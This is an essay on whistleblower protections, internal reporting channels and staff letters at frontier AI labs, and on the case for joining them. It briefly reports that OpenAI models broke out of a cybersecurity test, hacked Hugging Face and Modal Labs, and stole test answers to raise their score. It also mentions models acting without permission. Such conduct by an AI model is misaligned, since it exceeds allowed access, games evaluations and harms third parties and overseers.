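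Secrecy also makes whistleblowing harder at AI companies. The evidence may consist of tests on a model that nobody outside the company can use, and publishing the details could help an attacker. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes a lack of transparency across the industry and recommends whistleblower protection as one remedy. In most industries, a journalist, analyst or regulator can discover a fraud without an employee's help. Fewer outsiders have anything to examine at an AI company, so insiders matter more. But a regulator who receives an employee's report needs enough expertise to judge it in time to act before the model is released.

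### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign an exit agreement promising never to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth nearly $2 million as a result. By comparison, the whistleblowers in Dey's study lost a few thousand dollars a year.

Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not do so in future. It released most of them from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

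This is one of the clearer successes of public disclosure at an AI lab. OpenAI had used the terms for years and dropped them within a week of the first reports, so the publicity very likely caused the change. The demand was also easy to meet, because OpenAI had to give up a way of silencing critics but did not have to delay or change a product.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

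1. not to prohibit criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money an employee has earned;
2. to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

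The companies partly met the first two. The fourth is the most demanding, since a company would have to let employees decide when its procedures have failed. An employee could get that wrong, and a leak might help a competitor or an attacker. But without an exception like this, a company can block a warning by never answering it.

Lawmakers responded more readily than the labs, which were slower to take up the fourth request. The signatories had complained that whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct but not legal risks, and California and the US Senate have since considered protecting people who warn of dangers even when no one has broken the law.

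### The law in December 2026

California has protected some AI whistleblowers under SB 53 since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The US federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a proposal.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate |
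| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office; the public in some circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, and contractors in a later version | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers | The employer, Congress or the Justice Department |

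SB 53 protects only staff who work on safety risks, so an engineer who discovers a danger while building a product may have to rely on California's general law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The danger must also be large enough to cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

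An employee may find it easier to report that a company has broken its own promises. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. If a framework says only that the company may consider a pause, an employee can't report it for failing to pause.

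The EU's rules protect more kinds of people. Employees can go to the authorities without telling their employer first, and the AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent. However, the directive only protects reports of breaches, so it does not cover reports of dangers that the AI Act allows. The act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could often describe a neglected danger as a breach. It is less certain how much a European law would help a researcher in San Francisco who has been fired by an American employer.

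Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger, which Sayidali and colleagues consider a lower threshold than California's. It would also protect employees who reasonably believed what they reported, and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

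The bill was still in committee in June 2026, although 22 groups had written in support of it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The amendment does not appear to have become law by early December.

Federal law could also weaken California's protection for whistleblowers. A House proposal would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* say senators began negotiating an AI safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. A Senate draft from September would let the government block unsafe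 models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Whether the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 survived would depend on the final wording and on what Congress put in its place.

Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal act offers whistleblowers a share of any fine, and the EU directive does not require member states to pay rewards. The research on fraud suggests the lack of rewards matters, since rewards brought more employees forward while protection alone had no visible effect. Rewards would be hard to design for AI, because a disaster that a warning prevents produces no money to share. Congress could still offer a share of fines for breaking safety rules.

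### The labs' own reporting policies

In a policy published in October 2024, OpenAI explained how employees can report problems inside the company, including through an anonymous hotline, and confirmed that they may go to government agencies. Anthropic's safety framework from the same month let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the framework to the executive responsible for it. Anthropic also promised that no agreement would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Alphabet's general code of conduct, which provides a helpline and forbids retaliation but was not written with dangerous AI models in mind.

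Anthropic's promise about public criticism goes further than a hotline because it protects people who have given up on the company. Its reporting channel was narrower. It covered breaches of the framework, so a danger the framework had overlooked would not clearly qualify. OpenAI's policy covers more subjects. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, noted in mid-2025 that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, but only after the scandal over its exit agreements.

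SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to have an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a danger, and pass reports to its directors and officers at least every quarter. This resembles the official dissent channels in government, but the company's leaders can't easily claim later that nobody told them. Who investigates the reports matters too. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies' frameworks earned no credit for internal audit, and that only Anthropic's described in detail anything like an executive risk officer. At a company with neither, a report may end up with the managers who want to release the model.

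Public evidence of how employees use these channels is scarce, and the best-known recent dispute is hard to interpret. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a firing is retaliation. The firing may make other employees more cautious whichever account is true.

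A lab that wanted credit for its internal reporting channel could publish how many reports it received, how many it investigated and what it changed in response. Going by Stubben and Welch's evidence, outsiders should find a high number of reports more reassuring than a low one, and should be suspicious of a lab with thousands of employees and no reports. SB 53 will provide a small part of this information. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual totals of the reports the office has reviewed from AI companies' safety staff, but these totals will exclude concerns raised only within the company.

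## The arguments for and against joining a frontier AI lab

People can report a danger only if they can see it, and the dangers of AI are often easiest to see from inside one of the few companies that build the most capable models. Safety-minded people often give this as a reason to join a frontier lab. Opponents mostly accept that insiders see more, but think that they change little or that their presence does too much harm in other ways. Few of the people arguing are neutral, since several work at a lab or have ties to one, and others campaign against the labs.

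### Access to models, computing power and decision-makers

80,000 Hours bases much of its case for joining on access. The labs have the strongest models, plenty of computing power and skilled collaborators, which often make safety research go better. Some jobs there are directly about preventing a catastrophe, for example by testing models for dangerous behaviour or stopping thieves from copying them. So someone who suits one of these jobs may do more good there than anywhere else, even if the company as a whole makes the world more dangerous. Someone who drafts a lab's safety rules can also work with the people who will have to follow them.

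Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, added in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Your Biggest Lever*, 2026) that a safety technique helps only if somebody works through the details of putting it into a product, which is easier to do from inside a lab.

The main counterargument is that most jobs at a lab also bring dangerous AI closer, and even safety jobs can. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a way to control models. It also made them much more useful and so probably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of such research still reduces risk overall, but admits that experts disagree about which research does. It advises people to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress. This advice may be hard to follow, because some companies have encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try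 for other roles.

Access also matters more for some projects than for others. Redwood Research, an independent group, helped pioneer AI control, which tries to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its users. Todd therefore wants anyone joining a lab to have a concrete plan that needs the lab's resources. He also warns people to question their motives when they conclude that the best way to help the world is to take a well-paid job at a famous company.

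### Safety practices that others can copy

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, made a different argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin that July. He argued that companies will adopt a safety measure if they can do so without losing the race, and that a company in the race is in the best position to develop such measures and show that they are practical. A competitive lab that cares about safety can therefore make its rivals safer too, and can test policies that regulators might later require. One such measure is a set of filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help.

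Karnofsky's model is a farm animal welfare campaign that Open Philanthropy funded. Advocates asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Many agreed quickly because the change was cheap and protests were bad publicity. He estimated that companies had kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more.

The example supports outside campaigning at least as well as joining, since protesters won those promises without taking jobs at the companies. Karnofsky would probably answer that somebody first has to work out a standard that is cheap to meet, and that for AI this requires using a lab's models. Companies can also copy a standard superficially. Other labs soon followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues gave low scores to all the frameworks they assessed.

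The argument also doesn't cover expensive measures. Karnofsky accepts this, and thinks governments would have to make every company follow the same rules to get the risk really low. He aims to make the situation better, even if it is still not good.

Holden Karnofsky told Wiblin that he was not neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is the organisation Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours, two of the main sources of arguments for joining, are therefore less independent of each other, and of Anthropic, than they look.

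### Ten people at a careless company

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considered a much less responsible company in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). Its leaders pay lip service to the risks of AI, and only ten employees take seriously the danger that a model will act against its makers. They can gather evidence of danger and add safeguards that require little from the company, as long as it finds letting them work easier than firing them. Shlegeris concluded that ten such people are much better than none, because the first few safeguards could remove a lot of risk at a company that would otherwise do almost nothing.

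Commenters disputed how much the ten could get done. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost every useful safeguard affects other employees' work, if only because the safety staff have to keep asking colleagues for information. Shlegeris imagined the ten, who would make up 1% of a staff of 1,000, having 3% of the company's computing power. The sceptic expected about 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other research.

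The sceptic thought that even 0.3% was enough for some useful work, so the more important disagreement is about whether colleagues would cooperate. At the hospitals Kellogg studied, opponents of shorter hours could obstruct them by leaving tasks undone, and engineers in a hurry could obstruct a safeguard in the same way. The ten would need unusual political skill, and Todd thinks that most people who disagree with their company's mission last only a couple of years.

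The argument also assumes that few people at the lab would push for safeguards. One of its defenders in the same discussion said that it did not apply to Anthropic, where many employees would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place.

Critics also doubt that a new employee would learn of a danger in time. Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and they will probably restrict it further as their models become more dangerous. Recruits start near the bottom, so they may be the last to find out. Commenters on Shlegeris's post described a more extreme case, in which AI does so much of the work that a small trusted group can run a secret project. The best reply is that some of today's recruits will be senior staff in a few years, and that the people who test a model may see the results before the executives do. This reply is stronger for someone joining a testing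 team than for someone hoping to be promoted into one, especially if AI is advancing quickly.

### Objections to the lab and objections to the job

Some arguments against joining a lab are really arguments that the lab should not exist. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), for example, criticises Anthropic's founders for scaling up OpenAI's GPT models before they left to start the company. Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in November 2025, agrees that its researchers helped speed up AI.

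The conclusion that nobody should work at such a lab also requires the premise that whoever joins adds to whatever the company is already doing. This is true of most jobs, but not all. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting a powerful model from thieves is useful however irresponsible the company is, but that working in its communications department is not. Conversely, someone who thinks the world is better off with Anthropic might still advise the next good safety researcher to join a government institute that has fewer of them.

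Karnofsky defends the lab's existence by arguing that many AI companies don't want to slow down, so they aren't all trapped in a race they would like to leave. The public calls for a slowdown by heads of AI companies in September 2026 count somewhat against this, though calling for one is easy. Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, AI development would slow only slightly and the remaining companies would care less about safety. Even if he is right that leaving would do little to slow AI, it doesn't follow that a particular person would do any good by joining.

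Another objection concerns Anthropic's governance. A safety employee can often only advise, so their work matters only if leaders keep their commitments when doing so is expensive. Critics say Anthropic has quietly loosened some of its promises and that its board could not resist determined investors. A reader of Carlsmith's post noted that, as of November 2024, a trust independent of the investors controlled three of the five board seats, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and then replace the board. Carlsmith had not looked into the loosened promises in detail and thought they might have been reasonable changes, but he accepted that they showed the limits of voluntary policies.

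How much this matters depends on the job. A researcher who publishes a new way to detect deception helps other labs whatever Anthropic's board does, but someone who writes the conditions for pausing development depends almost completely on the board's decisions.

### Carlsmith's answers

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith answers most of these objections in unusual detail. He first considers the argument that his job of helping to write Claude's instructions might not matter much, because most of the danger may come from AIs that disobey their instructions. He partly agrees, but thinks that an obedient AI could also cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly designed, and that it may often be unclear whether an AI is obeying.

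His best guess was that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He felt worse about an AI industry without Anthropic, but noted that this comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. He did not think his decision depended on the answer, because he knew people who seemed to be doing good at institutions he thought much more likely to be harmful. This is the weakest step in his argument, because critics dispute whether such people do good, and he relied mainly on intuition.

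Working at Anthropic might also change his views. He had already published many of them, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with his new colleagues. But he would not promise to resist every change of mind, since he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That is reasonable, because his colleagues may sometimes be right. But being absorbed into the company would affect the judgement he uses to reach those conclusions. His published work is a better safeguard, because outsiders can compare it with what he writes later.

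In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked Carlsmith why someone with his job would accept Anthropic shares, which could lose a lot of value if he concluded that training or releasing a model was unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. He accepted them for now. He might donate some of the money, but he also cared about his own security and freedom, and about helping his family. He mentioned the idea of paying safety staff the same total in cash. That would remove this conflict without making safety jobs less attractive than others, though people can also become attached to a large salary.

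Carlsmith wrote that he would treat it as a strong reason to leave Anthropic if his agreement with the company or the pressures of the job kept him from the public writing he wanted to do. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, although he was speaking only for himself.

To avoid seeming to endorse the company, Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. Nobody who reads the whole post will mistake it for an advertisement, but many more people will hear only that a prominent researcher of AI risk has joined Anthropic. Short criticisms also spread further than long ones. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that Holly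 Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, responded with the word "Sellout", and that its writer had felt some understanding for Carlsmith until then.

### Pay, status and silence

Elmore had set out her reasons that April in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). She argued that one new employee can't change the direction of a company with a thousand staff, investors to satisfy and a race to win, and that the money, prestige and colleagues will change the employee instead. In her view, people who work at a lab, or hope to, also become less willing to criticise it in public, so the campaign for safer AI loses critics without gaining influence inside the labs.

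In 2016, however, she thought that safety-minded people should, on balance, join OpenAI, because the company was small enough for them to shape its culture. She believes this stopped being realistic around the time ChatGPT appeared.

One commenter replied that, from his impression of people at the labs, corruption did not seem inevitable. Evidence from other institutions, such as the Livermore weapons laboratory, suggests that a job can change people's views but does not show how often. Another commenter advised employees to spend much less than they earn, keep friends outside the company and state publicly in advance what would make them leave. Todd recommends making similar commitments in writing to friends who are willing to point out when one's standards slip. These precautions seem sensible, though nobody has tested them on lab employees.

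Elmore's claim about silence may be more important than her claim about corruption, because it also applies to people who never get a job at a lab. In the best reply, a commenter argued that working at a lab can give someone a better platform. The commenter thought a safety paper from Google DeepMind had influenced public debate much more than the same paper from an unaffiliated group would have. But only people the labs hire get that platform, so the reply doesn't address applicants who keep quiet in the hope of being hired.

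### Safety work that makes scaling acceptable

Remmelt Ellen's objection applies even to employees who keep all their convictions. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), Ellen argued that safety research makes models easier to sell, while a serious-looking safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Both help the lab build larger and more dangerous models. By this reasoning, a safety researcher can do net harm by joining, even if the research is good.

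The second premise is plausible, because investors and judges have readily given companies credit for policies that may have changed little. But a commenter asked what would happen if the idealist refused the job. The lab would hire someone a little less able and less worried about safety, and would still reassure people almost as well.

Ellen would prefer that outcome. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations together stopped recommending jobs at the labs, Ellen argued, many people would realise that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. This argument is about the effect of a shared refusal, not what one person adds. Nobody notices if one researcher turns down an offer, but a widely known boycott might make legislators trust the labs less. It would also leave fewer people inside the labs to object.

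80,000 Hours disagreed and continued to list lab jobs. Todd accepts that safety research sometimes speeds up AI, but he prefers that to a world in which AI advances almost as fast and nobody does the research.

### A break-even calculation

An invented example puts some of these arguments on one scale. Suppose a lab has a 30% chance of delaying a dangerous release, and a new safety-minded employee raises it to 34%. Call the value of a delay 1. A binding rule on all labs would be worth 10, because it would also cover competitors and later models. But the employee's presence makes legislators trust the lab slightly more, which lowers the chance of such a rule by *q*. Then

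net benefit = (0.34 − 0.30) × 1 − *q* × 10.

This is zero when *q* is 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. So if her presence reduces the chance of a rule from 20% to 19.6%, it cancels all the good she does inside. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Her gain in the chance of a delay | Fall in the chance of a rule that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 0.4 points |
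| The person hired in her place would have raised the chance to 33% | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| A rule is worth only three times as much as a delay | 4 points | 1.3 points |
| She would otherwise have campaigned for the rule and made it 0.2 points more likely | 4 points | 0.2 points |

The second row assumes that the replacement would not have increased legislators' trust in the lab. If the replacement were also a well-known safety researcher, the lab would gain much of the same trust without her, and she would be responsible only for the difference. Joining therefore looks worst for a famous critic who takes a job that an equally able but unknown person would have done, and best for an unknown engineer with rare skills.

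Her presence could also make a rule more likely. If she published evidence of danger that persuaded a few legislators and raised the chance of a rule by 0.4 percentage points, her total benefit would double. Carlsmith expects labs to be well placed to share such evidence and support regulation, while Elmore expects lab employees to say less in public. They therefore disagree about whether her presence would make a rule more or less likely, as well as by how much.

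Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and some would be almost impossible to measure. To reliably detect a fall from 20% to 19.6%, a researcher would need to compare two groups of similar attempts to pass a rule, with well over 100,000 attempts in each.

People therefore have to use their own estimates, which depend heavily on how dangerous they think AI is. The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Todd suggests this explains much of the disagreement about joining. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely and that safety research can't prevent it will value a rule that stops development far more than anything an employee can do. Small improvements inside the labs will matter more to someone who thinks humanity will probably avoid disaster and that nobody can stop AI development.

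### What each side predicts

The two sides also make different predictions about how labs will behave. Karnofsky expects labs to copy one another's safety measures when they are easy to adopt. He also thinks a lab known for acting responsibly will recruit more easily, which will push its competitors to improve. Shlegeris's argument implies that a careless company with ten worried employees will have safeguards that a similar company without such employees lacks.

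Elmore predicts that almost nothing would change at the labs if all their safety-minded staff left together. Ellen's argument implies that managers will move safety researchers onto commercial products when competition gets tougher, and that the labs will use the remaining safety work to reassure the public.

Both sides expect labs to produce good, cheap safety research, so finding it would not settle the dispute. Karnofsky expects it because it reduces risk at little cost, and Ellen expects it because it helps to sell the product. Decisions that cost a lab a lot of money are more informative, but supporters are not very confident that labs would make them. Carlsmith is wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on the company seriously damaging its own business. He thinks there may come a point when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if no other lab does, and he wishes he were more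 confident that it would.

Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky told Wiblin in an interview that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were ambiguous, he would stop only if he thought this would lead governments or other companies to act, according to the passage a reader quoted under Carlsmith's post. The evidence may well be ambiguous when the decision comes, so a leader who followed this policy might keep going, much as Elmore would predict. Karnofsky and Elmore would differ more clearly if a model showed concrete signs of malice, because he would stop, while Elmore would expect the company to continue whatever its safety staff advised.

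## Staff letters, protests and resignations at AI companies

Karnofsky and Elmore disagree about what a lab would do if its staff wanted it to give up money or speed for safety. Since 2018, employees at AI companies have made several such demands publicly, mostly by signing letters and sometimes by resigning.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help select targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google had more than 80,000 employees at the time, so perhaps one in twenty signed. Its leaders defended the contract but later decided not to renew it. They also published principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance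 that violated international norms.

The Maven protest does well on the four-part test. Employees objected before Google had to decide whether to renew the contract, and the leaders' first response suggests that they would otherwise have kept it. Google could afford to drop the contract because it made most of its money from advertising. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the military's.

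The weapons pledge that employees had won lasted for more than six years. Google was free to withdraw it at any time, and removed it from its website in February 2025.

### The 2023 letter at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had far more power in November 2023, and they used it against the board. The directors had a duty to a non-profit's mission, not to investors, so in principle they could restrain the company. On November 17 they removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman had his job back within five days and still runs the company. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him soon left the board.

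In Hirschman's terms, this threat of exit worked so well because losing nearly all its staff would have ruined OpenAI, while Microsoft's offer meant that the staff would lose little by leaving. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale, though some simply thought that the board had behaved badly or explained itself poorly. Whatever their reasons, they defeated the people with the most formal power to slow the company down. A powerful workforce therefore doesn't necessarily make a lab more cautious.

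### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight. In late February, employees at Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the leaders of both companies to refuse too.

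Lee (2026) counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI on February 27. A day later there were 573 and 93, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and the total eventually approached 1,000. Google had about 187,000 employees, so 573 signers were about 0.3% of them. Former employees could also sign, so the share of current employees may have been lower. But most Google employees do not work on AI, and the share among those who do was probably much larger.

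OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's position, but on February 28 it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon allowing all lawful uses. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

Google employees tried again in April with a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. Close to 600 people signed at first and about 1,000 in the end. Google went ahead with a deal and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Its contract includes a statement that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this does not bind the Pentagon. Google also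 has to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the result "shameful".

Neither company did what its employees asked. The part of its contract that OpenAI has published does seem to restrict some kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's contract does not. OpenAI's staff may have helped bring this about, but its customers were objecting at the same time.

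Google's employees had less influence than in 2018, partly because Google now risked more by refusing the deal. Several competitors had accepted the same terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products. Layoffs and the prospect of AI replacing engineers had also made threats to resign less worrying to the company. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, said the company had also closed its internal social network and many mailing lists. Like the surgical trainees at Bayshore, Google's critics had lost the places where they could organise. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not even know about the deal.

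### From Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism to "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter with the most signers in 2026 was about the speed of AI development. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Six days later, coverage of a new essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported that he wanted the government to require safety testing.

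On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, where they stole the test answers to improve their score. They had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test.

A week later, on July 28, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon become automated and speed up beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They wrote that each company was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

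OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The day after its publication, Altman told reporters that he had already discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

### Who signed

The Right to Warn letter of 2024 had 13 signers. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026). The first-day signers included 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later passed 1,300.

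Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company had signed by that evening. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces his figures:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees according to LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

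These percentages are rough. LinkedIn counts everyone who lists a company as their employer, which may include contractors and former employees. If 1,000 of Anthropic's 5,567 were contractors or former employees, its share would be 12%. The figure for Google DeepMind is less reliable, because most of the signers counted for it gave their employer only as Google, and at least one worked in Google's cloud business. Measured against all of Google, the share would be about 0.1%. Trask also counted signers by searching the page for each company's name, which could have picked up mentions in job titles and comments.

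The ranking of the companies is probably right, since Anthropic's share is about three times OpenAI's. But it does not show that Anthropic's employees were the most willing to defy their employer, because Amodei and several other founders had also signed the letter. Joe Carlsmith signed it too, so joining Anthropic had evidently not stopped him from warning about AI in public. His signature is weak evidence of independence, though, because his chief executive had signed the same letter.

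### What the letter changed

*Pacing the Frontier* does badly on the first part of the four-part test, because the signers were objecting to a lack of government action, not to anything their employers had decided. Their employers agreed with them. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, which had taken much the same position almost eight weeks earlier.

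The companies did change their conduct that summer. OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, and by early September both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. The companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence than the endorsements.

But the letter probably did not cause OpenAI's pause. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to stop training, and Mowshowitz, writing the day after the letter appeared, already knew of a podcast in which Altman had described a partial halt. Anthropic's pause also followed incidents at the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a late September *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months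 before the models began hacking other companies. If so, staff had warned the company privately without success, and it acted only once the danger had become public, which is a further reason to give the incidents most of the credit.

The pauses were also limited. On August 28, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model, 38 days after disclosing the break-in. The following week, it released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time.

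The letter more plausibly changed what people knew about opinion inside the labs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Before July, a worried researcher at Google could not easily tell how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic shared their concerns, and neither could politicians. A reader of Mowshowitz's post who sometimes speaks to policymakers wrote that credible public signals give them political cover to act.

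Staff also have their strongest case here on the replacement question. If the labs had employed few people with these worries, their chief executives could still have called for government action after the break-in, but sceptics would have found it easier to dismiss those calls as a bid for favourable rules. It is much harder to say whether the executives would have wanted government action without years of pressure from worried colleagues. Some of the executives shared these worries, so even a perfect record of the summer's meetings might not separate the influence of staff from the executives' own views.

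Another of Mowshowitz's readers thought employee letters work when they pressure the company's own management, as the 2023 letter did, and expected this one to fail because it was aimed at the government. The Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic partly supports this view, because a government loses little if another company's engineers resign. But the Manhattan Project scientists showed in 1946 that experts can sometimes sway Congress without threatening to leave.

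### Was the letter too soft?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter was progress but well short of candid. Mowshowitz quotes his clause-by-clause comments at length. The letter's opening line says that AI could help create a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

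He also objected that the signers wanted time for "security measures" and "oversight", terms that he thought made the problem sound ordinary. In his view, security measures would be useless against machines that were rapidly improving their own intelligence. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control.

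Mowshowitz agreed that this would have been a better sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. He believed the organisers had found about the strongest wording that so many prominent people would accept.

That seems right, but it supports part of Soares's criticism. Soares guessed that companies' communications teams had fought over the text, and Altman's remark that OpenAI helped to shape it makes this more likely. A letter that a company helps to write will seldom contain demands that are hard for the company to meet. The signers attracted more people, including famous ones, by asking for something their employers could endorse without changing any plans. A letter from fewer people demanding that their own labs stop a particular training run would have been better evidence of what staff could make a lab do.

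### Jacob Coxon's resignation

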